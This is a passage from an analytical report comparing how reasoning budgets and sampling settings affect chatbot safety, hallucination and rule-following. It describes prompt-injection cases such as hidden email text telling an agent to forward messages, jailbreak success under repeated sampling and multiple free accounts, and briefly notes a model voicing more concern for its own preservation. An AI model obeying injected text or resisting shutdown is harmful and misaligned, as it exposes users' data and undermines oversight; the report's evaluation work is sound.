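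All 100 of those successes against Opus 5 came from four scenarios, so they are much weaker evidence than 100 independent successes would be. In the original coding test, a safety classifier also diverted many Opus 5 requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The older model answered 57 per cent of the requests that received a valid response, so those figures partly describe Opus 4.8. The classifier diverted no Sonnet 5 requests in that test, and Sonnet 5's result against the stronger attacker is probably the best single piece of evidence here that reasoning still protects against attacks.

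The absolute rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Gray Swan trained its attackers on the same scenarios it used for testing, and real attackers rarely get 200 attempts at a known target. Comparing the rates with reasoning on and off is more informative than either rate alone.

Anthropic's filters, which check web pages and other tool results before the model acts on them, didn't consistently remove the difference in attack success between models run with and without reasoning. Against the stronger coding attacker, the filters brought the success rate for Opus 5 down to 18 per cent with reasoning and 17 per cent without. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 16 per cent with reasoning and 38 per cent without. In computer use, the filters left Sonnet 5 slightly safer without reasoning, with a success rate of 1.0 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent with reasoning. A provider can't assume that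 a filter will make up for a smaller reasoning budget, so it has to test the two together.

Earlier system cards were unreliable on how turning reasoning off affects resistance to these attacks. Gray Swan discovered that its tests of Claude 5 models "without thinking" had allowed the models to reason because Anthropic had changed a default setting, so both groups of tests in the comparison included reasoning. The figures in the table use the corrected settings.

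One result for an older model favours turning reasoning off. With its safeguards on, Opus 4.8 followed 0.5 per cent of the instructions planted in a browser when it reasoned and none when it didn't, according to VentureBeat. The test involved 129 environments with ten attempts in each, so 0.5 per cent is about six successful attacks. The difference is too small to be strong evidence against reasoning, but the result shows that reasoning can add little protection when safeguards are good.

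OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August versions of Sol and Luna, provides safety results that apply more directly to free users. It reports results at the models' lowest reasoning settings because most usage takes place there. This is a sensible choice, since a test at high effort could make the free default look safer than it is. OpenAI found that both models resisted jailbreaks about as well as their recent predecessors and injected instructions about as well as earlier Instant models.

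Those comparisons don't show what a free user gains by pressing Think, because the earlier models were also fast ones. OpenAI describes the jailbreak results as directional rather than definitive. The injection test used known attacks and was too easy to be very informative. Sol got a perfect score, and by September OpenAI had dropped the test because recent models scored too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

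OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra raised resistance from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent in its newer and harder injection tests, which cut the failure rate by a factor of about eighteen. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training Astra against an automated attacker. Similar training might also protect a quick-answering model, which would weaken the link between reasoning and safety. But Astra is a large model for demanding tasks, so its results don't show how Luna would perform.

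Less evidence is available for Google's models. VentureBeat reported that Google, in its documents for Gemini 3, claimed greater resistance to injected instructions without giving a figure. OpenAI's original GPT-5.6 system card plots performance against reasoning effort. If developers reported jailbreak and injection results this way, users of any chatbot could see how much protection they lose at a lower setting.

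### Who is harmed

In Anthropic's example of a harmful injected instruction, hidden text in an email tells an AI agent to forward the last month of internal messages to a stranger. The user only has to ask for a summary of their inbox to be exposed. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them, including which plan they use.

The harm an injected instruction can do to a free user depends on what the chatbot can access. If it can only chat and search the web, the instruction might distort a product recommendation or add a dangerous link, but it can't forward the user's emails. A free user who lets Codex work on their files takes a greater risk. Reasoning helps most consistently against injected instructions, so a lower reasoning budget matters most for attacks that would harm the free user.

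In the tests with secret keys, the victim would usually be a business that built an application on the model and put confidential information in the model's instructions. Its customers could also be harmed if the key gave access to their data.

Most jailbreaks harm people other than the attacker, who can leave Think off if quick answers are easier to break. A Plus subscriber can do the same by selecting Instant. Giving free users more reasoning by default would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker unless the provider also removed the quick setting or protected it in some other way. The free tier does make repeated attempts cheaper, because an attacker can open new accounts without paying.

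Self-harm is an important exception, because a person in crisis who persuades a chatbot to provide dangerous information has technically jailbroken it but is also the one in danger. OpenAI's tests with human attackers included self-harm, and the lowest level of reasoning did worst overall. OpenAI didn't publish separate results for self-harm, so we can't tell whether reasoning helped as much there as it did across all subjects.

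A model can improve against one kind of attack without improving against the other. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every reported injection test. But when it worked as an agent without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The two kinds of attack can harm different people, so a provider that reports only one of these results leaves out some of the potential victims.

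Pressing Think before asking ChatGPT to work through unfamiliar web pages is a reasonable precaution for free users. It takes a little time, and on balance the evidence on injected instructions favours it, though the Claude results suggest it won't always help.

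## Reasoning budget, factual errors and following rules

Pressing Think protects less reliably against false answers. A model can get a factual question wrong because it never learned the fact, can't retrieve a fact it did learn, or draws the wrong conclusion from facts it has. Extra reasoning affects each kind of error differently.

### Three sources of factual error

A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because birthdays follow no pattern. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination describes asking the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper's mathematical analysis predicts that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training will get at least about 20 per cent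 of birthdays wrong.

A model that has learned a fact may still fail to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Oasis, who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

Miscounting letters is an error of inference. When OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered two or three in each of ten separate trials, though the right answer is one. Models process the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes counting its letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and answered correctly.

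Extra reasoning should help most with errors of inference, because the model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. It may help with retrieval if those steps bring up something related to the missing fact. But it can't supply a fact that was absent from the training data. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, express this limit as an inequality:

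I(right answer; model's answer) ≤ I(right answer; model)

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The model's answer can't contain more information about the right answer than the model acquired in training. If training gave it no information about someone's birthday, the right-hand side is zero, and the model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing correctly, however long it reasons. The limit doesn't apply if the model can search the web, which gives it another source of information.

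### How reasoning helps a model retrieve facts

Calderon and colleagues measured how common retrieval failures are by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had learned a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared, then asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked four questions about the fact without the text, two in each direction. A model passed only if it got all four questions right more often than not.

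The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had learned 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to retrieve between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning, and 11 or 12 per cent with it.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had learned but couldn't retrieve directly, and at most 20 per cent of the facts it didn't seem to have learned. Some of those latter correct answers were probably educated guesses, and the test may have failed to detect some facts that the model had learned.

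Reasoning helped most with obscure facts. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's retrieval by 20 percentage points for facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and by 11 points for facts from the most visited. If medical questions follow the same pattern, a quick answer is more likely to be wrong about an unusual medicine than about ibuprofen.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash answer factual questions that require no working out. The first is that part of the benefit comes from the additional computation, whatever the words are. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without reasoning. The benefit on these questions increased with the length of the filler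 up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to find. Without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed all ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the facts from its list, leaving out the answer, and it again answered correctly.

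False facts in the reasoning can also lead to wrong answers. The final answer was right 41 per cent of the time when every fact the researchers could check in the reasoning was correct, and 26 per cent of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions explain part of this difference, since they tend to produce errors in both the reasoning and the answer. But a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

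### Why accuracy can conceal false answers

These two studies mainly counted right answers. A user who asks about a medicine is usually better off with "I don't know" than with a false answer, however, and extra reasoning can increase right and false answers at the same time. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions twice:

| | Quick answers | After long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 35 | 41 |
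| False | 10 | 34 |
| "I don't know" | 55 | 25 |

After long reasoning, the model attempts 30 questions it had previously declined, and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. Its accuracy rises from 35 to 41 per cent, but it makes more than three times as many false statements.

Most tests would rank the long reasoning higher, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a false answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that OpenAI examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI argues that developers who optimise models for these tests end up with models that guess, because guessing loses no points.

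The company proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a false answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering is worthwhile only when the model is confident enough. With a threshold of 50 per cent, each false answer loses one point. The quick answers in the example would then score 35 − 10 = 25 points, and the answers after long reasoning would score 41 − 34 = 7.

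### Some reasoning and more reasoning

Zhao and colleagues recorded right answers, false answers and abstentions for 14 models without search access. They told most of the models to answer only when sure. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80 per cent of the questions when given that instruction, so the researchers omitted it for those two.

One comparison was between reasoning turned off or set to a minimum and a modest amount of reasoning, averaging about 190 to 620 tokens. The table shows the results on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The remaining responses were abstentions.

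| Model | Right, without reasoning | Right, with reasoning | False, without reasoning | False, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% | 3.4% | 48.6% | 33.1% |

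Reasoning reduced false answers in four of the six models, sometimes by a lot. The two Qwen models declined more questions but didn't get more right, which suggests that they had never learned most of the answers. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 58 per cent of the questions without reasoning but attempted many of them with it, often incorrectly.

The benefit of reasoning was clearer on questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's accuracy on a set of such questions rose from 15 to 65 per cent with reasoning, while its false answers rose only from 10 to 15 per cent.

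Increasing the budget further helped much less. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning on SimpleQA grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens, its rate of false answers rose by more than 15 percentage points. The rate rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It fell for Grok-3 mini and one of the small DeepSeek models. For most of the 14 models, accuracy didn't improve consistently.

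Most of these changes occurred because the models became more or less willing to answer. At high effort, 95 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" in its reasoning without finding any real evidence, and its answer was wrong. Grok-3 mini became more cautious with more effort. In 93 per cent of the cases where more effort prevented a false answer, it declined to answer.

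Free users may therefore benefit a lot from getting a little reasoning instead of none, but may gain nothing more from ten times that amount.

### Reasoning and the willingness to say "I don't know"

Some questions have no right answer, or can't be answered without more information. For example, a dog owner might ask how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or explain why it can't give a dose.

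*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary problems. A language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human judgements 88 per cent of the time on a sample.

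The researchers compared two open reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24 per cent less often on average when they should have abstained, and they often invented the missing information. Their reasoning often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising that a problem has no solution but fail to say so.

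This 24 per cent drop measures the effect of reasoning training. A provider that gives free users a smaller reasoning budget doesn't undo the training, so its model may still be too willing to answer. Many comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones also fail to isolate the effect of the reasoning budget. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies that found more hallucination in reasoning models.

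Kirichenko and colleagues also raised the reasoning budget of a single model, s1.1, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved, but its ability to abstain stayed about the same on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. OpenAI had earlier found that o1-preview and o1-mini attempted fewer SimpleQA questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggests that the o1 models may have used their reasoning to recognise when they didn't know an answer. The effect on abstention evidently depends on how a developer trains the model, and reasoning does not consistently make models more or less likely to abstain.

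### Results from 2026

In most tests on newer models, the reasoning budget has little effect on hallucination. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on an artificial world that the researchers define, so they can check every answer. GPT-5.5 hallucinated 4.8 per cent of the time with reasoning off, 5.0 per cent at low and medium effort, and 4.8 per cent at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose slightly, from 7.2 per cent without reasoning to 8.1 per cent at the maximum setting. Most of that increase came from questions about cause and effect, where the rate rose from about 20 to 27 per cent.

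*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than ordinary ones, but a larger reasoning budget didn't increase hallucination. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that its false answers on SimpleQA increased with effort. Either result alone would be a poor guide to how the model behaves at different effort settings. The *PhantomBench* comparison is also less certain because gpt-oss-20b often ran out of tokens at its higher settings.

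*HalluHard* (2026) is closer to ordinary use, with 950 multi-turn conversations on law, research, medicine and programming. Turning reasoning on reduced hallucinations, but additional effort didn't necessarily reduce them further. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in older models. This suggests that whether a free user gets any reasoning matters more than how much.

More reasoning may help users even when the hallucination rate stays flat. A model might turn some abstentions into right answers while making just as many false statements. To show whether this happens, developers would need to publish right answers, false answers and abstentions at each effort level.

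### Search access

More reasoning cannot supply facts that a model never learned, but web search can help with them. In *HalluHard*, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in more than 60 per cent of cases without web search and in more than 30 per cent with it.

Reasoning also becomes more useful when a model can search. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions whose answers are hard to find. With a search tool, raising the reasoning budget increased accuracy from 41 to 53 per cent and reduced false answers from 17 to 8 per cent. Without the tool, the higher budget led the model to use almost twenty times as many reasoning tokens, but it got no more questions right and its false answers rose by over 10 percentage points. Free ChatGPT users can search the web, but a model that reasons less may make poorer use of what it finds.

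It is unclear whether free versions search less often. WordLift's *The New Outskirts of the Web* reports that a smaller ChatGPT model searched the web in 10.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 47.4 per cent for larger models. WordLift calls the first group "free-like" and the second "paid-like". But all the conversations came from business accounts, and WordLift sorted them by the name of the model that answered, so they may not resemble what free users ask or receive.

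The sample is also very small, at 56 conversations. WordLift's percentages imply that the smaller model searched in 4 out of 37 and the larger ones in 9 out of 19. People may have chosen larger models for questions that needed research. The search rate and the share of answers that relied only on the model's memory together cover less than half of the smaller model's answers, and WordLift doesn't explain the rest. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since the article advises businesses on making themselves visible to AI.

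WordLift describes the result as a directional signal, which may overstate its strength. The smaller model was GPT-5.3 mini, which free users no longer get by default. No larger study seems to have compared search rates on real free and paid accounts, though it would be fairly easy to ask the same questions on both plans and count the searches.

Search can't prevent every false answer. OpenAI points out that search may not help a model count letters, and that a model trained to guess will still tend to guess when the search finds nothing useful.

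### Reasoning and simple rules

A chatbot can also fail by breaking a rule, even if everything it says is true. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow instructions such as writing at least 400 words or mentioning AI three times. One test set had 541 prompts with up to three simple rules each. Another had 1,150 instructions with more complicated rules, some of which depended on others. The researchers compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to reason step by step.

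Reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models on the simple rules and in every model on the complicated ones. The small open model Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2 to 59.0 per cent on the simple rules. Models trained to reason lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 90.6 per cent of the simple rules normally and 90.2 per cent in its reasoning mode. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 per cent, against 85.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, although the two also differ in training. Since commercial chatbots now use models trained to reason, these small losses are a better guide to their behaviour than Llama's large one.

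The researchers read the answers to find out what had gone wrong. In some cases, the model planned the content carefully but exceeded a word limit. In others, it added something potentially useful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that was supposed to be entirely in another language. Reasoning did help the model follow some rules, such as formatting data correctly and using the letter q six times.

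Content added to be helpful could also break a safety rule. A chatbot told never to suggest a dose might reason that the user would find one useful and include it. Li and colleagues didn't test rules of this kind, so their results raise the possibility but don't show how often it happens.

Reasoning for every prompt may also be unnecessary. When the researchers trained a classifier to select the prompts that needed reasoning, Llama 3 8B's compliance with simple rules recovered from 59.0 to 69.7 per cent. That was worse than its score without any reasoning, but most of the other models came close to their no-reasoning scores.

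### Distracting information

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which models get worse as they reason for longer. In one, the user has an apple and an orange, and the model has to work out how many fruits there are from a prompt that also contains irrelevant probabilities or computer code. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but when it reasoned at length, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent on prompts with probabilities and to around 80 per cent on prompts with code. It tended to return to the irrelevant details even after considering the simple answer.

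OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and it improved with a larger reasoning budget when the distraction was code. Weaknesses varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, expressed more concern for its own preservation when it reasoned for longer.

The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, models remained highly accurate with long reasoning. The results therefore show that long reasoning can do harm, but not that it usually does.

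On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 did better when researchers gave it a larger reasoning budget. When it chose how long to reason, its longer attempts at the same puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones. A model may reason for longer because it is stuck, so the second result doesn't show that a smaller budget would have helped. The first result is closer to what happens when a provider limits reasoning.

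### Conflicting instructions and long policies

Rules are harder to follow when something in the conversation conflicts with them. For example, a developer might forbid a shopping assistant to promise refunds, and a customer might insist that a manager has already approved one. The assistant has to notice this and decide whose instruction takes priority.

The best evidence that reasoning helps models handle conflicting instructions comes from the tests of injected instructions by Anthropic and by Wu and colleagues, where reasoning usually made models better at ignoring the injected text. The right priority is fairly clear in those tests because a stranger's text competes with a legitimate request. It is less clear when a developer and a user disagree, because both have some authority over the model. There seem to be no published tests that vary the reasoning budget for such disagreements,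 or that require a model to apply a policy several pages long. OpenAI trains models to apply written rules as they reason, which suggests that removing the reasoning would matter, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

More reasoning effort doesn't always help a model decide when to disregard a request. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini, which free ChatGPT users had as their Thinking option earlier in the year, on requests to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model correctly left the code alone 61.5 per cent of the time at low effort and 65.8 per cent at the highest setting, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Changing the prompt made a larger difference, and the researchers concluded that a model needs to be told that doing nothing is acceptable.

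Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that models abstained more often when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) described when not to give a definite answer. Such an instruction uses far fewer tokens than long reasoning, so a provider could easily include it on the free tier.

### What a smaller budget is likely to change

Free users are probably most disadvantaged on questions that require several steps. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together may need the model to recall how each one works, notice that both affect the kidneys, and apply this to their condition. A model that answers quickly can fail at any of these steps even if it has learned all the relevant facts. It is also more likely to fail to recall obscure facts when it answers without reasoning.

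A smaller reasoning budget shouldn't make a model less accurate about facts it never learned. It may make the model invent answers more or less often, depending on the model. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash made things up less often because it declined most of the difficult questions, while GPT-5 mini was much worse. A free user can't tell which kind of model they have from the length of its reasoning.

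Less reasoning is most likely to weaken rule-following when the model has to recognise a conflict and apply a clear priority. Models may follow simple requirements, such as a word limit, slightly more reliably with less reasoning. Many safety rules fall between these two cases. For example, a ban on romantic roleplay with teenagers is short, but to apply it the model may have to infer a user's age from several remarks and keep to the rule when the user objects.

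## Sampling settings and repeated attempts

A chatbot can follow a rule in one conversation and break it in the next, even if both users type the same words, because software chooses each token of a reply partly at random. A provider could in principle use different settings for this choice on its free and paid plans.

### How software draws a token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it draws a token according to those probabilities. Suppose someone makes a harmful request and the reply can start with only three tokens: "Sorry" (90 per cent), "That" (8 per cent) and "Sure" (2 per cent).

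Temperature, written *T*, changes these probabilities before the draw. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, then divides each result by their sum so that they add up to 100 per cent. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature favours the most likely token, and a higher one makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token.

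Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. The software adds up the probabilities, from the most likely token down, and discards the remaining tokens once the total reaches a set value.

| First token | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 99.2% | 90% | 69.1% | 91.8% |
| "That" | 0.8% | 8% | 20.6% | 8.2% |
| "Sure" | 0.05% | 2% | 10.3% | 0% |

In the last column, "Sorry" and "That" together reach 98 per cent, so the software discards "Sure". At a temperature of 2, they would reach only about 90 per cent, so the software would keep "Sure" at the same top-p setting.

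A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens however unlikely they are. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025), an automated search for jailbreaks in the open model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded more often with top-k than with top-p, probably for this reason. The paper also notes that nearly all jailbreak research uses a temperature of 0, although deployed chatbots typically sample at random.

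The opening of a reply strongly affects whether it is a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at 91 harmful prompts that the small open model Qwen2.5-7B refused at a temperature of 0, and 87 of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, 43 per cent of the replies diverged from the original opening within four tokens. About half of those were refusals in different words, and the rest no longer began with a recognised refusal.

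A prompt therefore has a probability of being refused, which may be 100, 98 or 50 per cent, and a single test samples only one response.

### What changing the settings does

In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Huang, Gupta and colleagues used this randomness to attack open models of the time. Just changing settings such as temperature made the models much more likely to give harmful answers. Anyone who downloads an open model can change these settings, but a chatbot's provider normally chooses them for its users.

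Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how stable refusals are at ordinary settings. Larsen gave four open models 876 harmful requests, running each request at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each temperature. Another model classified each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the classification varied across the 20 runs for 18 to 28 per cent of the requests.

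The classifier's verdict changed across the five seeds for 7.8 per cent of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4 per cent at temperature 1. Some variation remains at temperature 0 because graphics chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. The classifier also gave different verdicts on identical text in at least 9 of the 81 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour appeared to change at temperature 0.

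Higher temperature made the models less consistent but not more compliant. They gave full help least often at temperature 1, in 3 per cent of cases, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to be useful. The unstable requests were mostly borderline ones. Verdicts on copyright requests were unstable 89 per cent of the time, whereas none of the 15 self-harm requests met Larsen's threshold for instability. The sample is small, but the result suggests that clear safety training can make a refusal much more reliable.

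Howard and colleagues tested seven open models, both older and newer, at higher temperatures. They took the prompts that each model refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten more answers to each one. At a temperature of 1, between 3 and 17 per cent of these prompts got at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. At a temperature of 2, the range was 14.5 to 38 per cent. Some of these answers were harmless, because some of the prompts were innocent questions that the model had wrongly refused.

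For jailbreaks, the effect of temperature is less clear. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that raising the target model's temperature from 0 to 1 changed the measured success rate by at most 18 percentage points, with no consistent direction. The judge's temperature mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut one attack's measured success rate from 86 to 32 per cent when success required ten harmful verdicts in a row. Some of these measurements used only ten prompts, so a single prompt could change the result by ten percentage points.

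*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that attacks on two small reasoning models consistently succeeded more often as temperature rose. The increase was steep above 0.8 on one difficult set of jailbreaks. Top-p and top-k had milder effects.

Very high temperatures clearly weaken refusals, but the evidence is mixed for temperatures between 0 and 1, the ordinary range. A small difference in temperature between two plans would probably matter less than users' ability to repeat a request on either plan.

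### The chance of at least one failure

The formula for slips in visible reasoning also works for repeated attempts. If a model gives a forbidden answer with probability *p* each time someone tries a certain attack, and attempts are independent, it holds out *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Attempts | *p* = 0.2% | *p* = 0.01% |
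|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 63% | 5% |
| 5,000 | more than 99.9% | 39% |

Both models would look safe in a test that tried each attack once. After 500 attempts, the less safe model has probably failed, while the safer one probably hasn't. Even the safer model is more likely than not to fail within 7,000 attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how misleading a single attempt can be. They gave Llama 2 7B, a small, old open model, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. It refused all 50 when they tried each request once. They then tried each request 100 times at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. A strict automated judge found at least one harmful answer for 50 per cent of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42 per cent.

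A cruder judge that only looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry" put the success rate at 100 per cent, because it counted incoherent text as success. Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake, so a high success rate after many attempts needs careful checking.

Rare failures also matter when nobody is attacking the model. If a million people each ask a question that the model answers dangerously once in 10,000 times, about 100 of them will get a dangerous answer.

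### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula often overstates the risk when *p* is an average over many prompts. Howard and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 1, and about 5.5 per cent of them failed to repeat the model's original refusal. If attempts were independent and *p* were the same for every prompt, about 43 per cent of prompts would have produced a failure within ten answers, but only 17 per cent did.

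The likely reason is that failures were concentrated on certain prompts. If one prompt in ten fails half the time and the others never fail, the average failure rate is 5 per cent. Ten attempts will then produce at least one failure on almost all of the weak prompts and none on the rest, so the share of prompts that fail at least once levels off at about 10 per cent instead of reaching the 40 per cent that the formula predicts.

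Larsen's results show the same concentration. Across the four models, only 454 combinations of model and prompt, or 13 per cent, produced full help at least once. For half of these, an attacker could expect to need no more than two attempts. But Larsen's 20 draws would have missed most prompts that produce full help once in a thousand attempts.

A similar limit appears with thousands of attempts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of an attack that keeps changing the capitalisation and order of letters in a request. Against a version of Llama 2 7B with additional safety training, the attack succeeded on 17.3 per cent of requests within 1,200 attempts and 22 per cent within 7,200. If the attempts had been independent with a constant *p*, the second figure would have been about 68 per cent. Better training can greatly reduce the success of even a persistent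 attack. Without the additional training, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the paper's own training method reduced this to 14 per cent.

Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that most of the harmful behaviour they could detect appeared within about three answers per prompt. But they tested very small models, and an attacker with a specific aim may need only one rare success.

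An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next. Attempts within a single conversation also affect one another, since the model's earlier refusals are part of the input for its next answer.

The free tier affects *n* as well as *p*. Free text chats in ChatGPT no longer have a cap, so an attacker can make more attempts without paying. Account monitoring reduces *n*. If a provider closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attack with a *p* of 0.2 per cent has a 3.9 per cent chance of success. But someone who opens ten free accounts gets 200 attempts and a 33 per cent chance. None of these studies measured how quickly providers close such accounts, or whether they monitor free and paying users differently.

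### Choosing the safest of several answers

A provider can also use repeated draws for protection. *Saffron-1* (2025) describes the basic method, known as best-of-N sampling:

1. The model writes *N* answers to the same prompt.
2. A second model scores each answer.
3. The system returns the answer with the highest score.

In theory, this is very effective. If each answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of being unsafe and the scorer never makes a mistake, choosing from four answers fails only when all four are unsafe. The chance of that is 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000.

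But attempts aren't independent for the defender either. If the 5 per cent average again comes from one prompt in ten that fails half the time, the chance that all four answers are unsafe is about 1 in 160. With a perfect scorer, that is still one eighth of the risk from drawing a single answer.

Generating more answers takes more compute. With a 1,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, the model processes 1,500 tokens for one answer and 5,000 for eight, even if the system processes the prompt only once. Scoring the answers takes further compute, so a provider that wanted to save money could reserve this protection for subscribers.

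In practice, the benefit depends heavily on the scorer. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 adversarial prompts. They filtered out answers that looked unsafe, then chose the remaining answer that a scoring model rated highest. A separate classifier checked the chosen answer.

With one draw, 9.1 per cent of the answers that passed the filter were unsafe. With 256 draws, the figure was 13.4 per cent using a scorer called Beaver and 6.8 per cent using another scorer, Skywork. The answers and the filter were the same for both scorers, so the difference came from how they ranked the answers.

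More draws can make the output less safe because the filter occasionally lets an unsafe answer through. If the scorer ranks that answer above all the safe ones, the system returns it. Wachi and colleagues calculate that if each draw has a 1 per cent chance of producing such an answer, the system will return an unsafe one at least 63 per cent of the time with 100 draws and 99 per cent with 500. The formula is the same as for repeated attempts, except that here the provider makes them.

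Their system chose the highest-rated answer that passed a safety filter, so the results don't show what would happen if it chose the safest answer instead. That might well reduce harmful answers further, but it could also favour needless refusals of harmless questions. Imperfect scorers also cause problems outside safety. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems first rose, then fell as the number of draws increased.

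Another option is to take a majority vote, and Larsen's data give a rough idea of how much this helps. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of all 20 answers 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95.1 per cent for the majority of three answers and 97.8 per cent for the majority of ten. Tripling the number of answers therefore made the verdict slightly more consistent, though a consistent verdict can still be unsafe.

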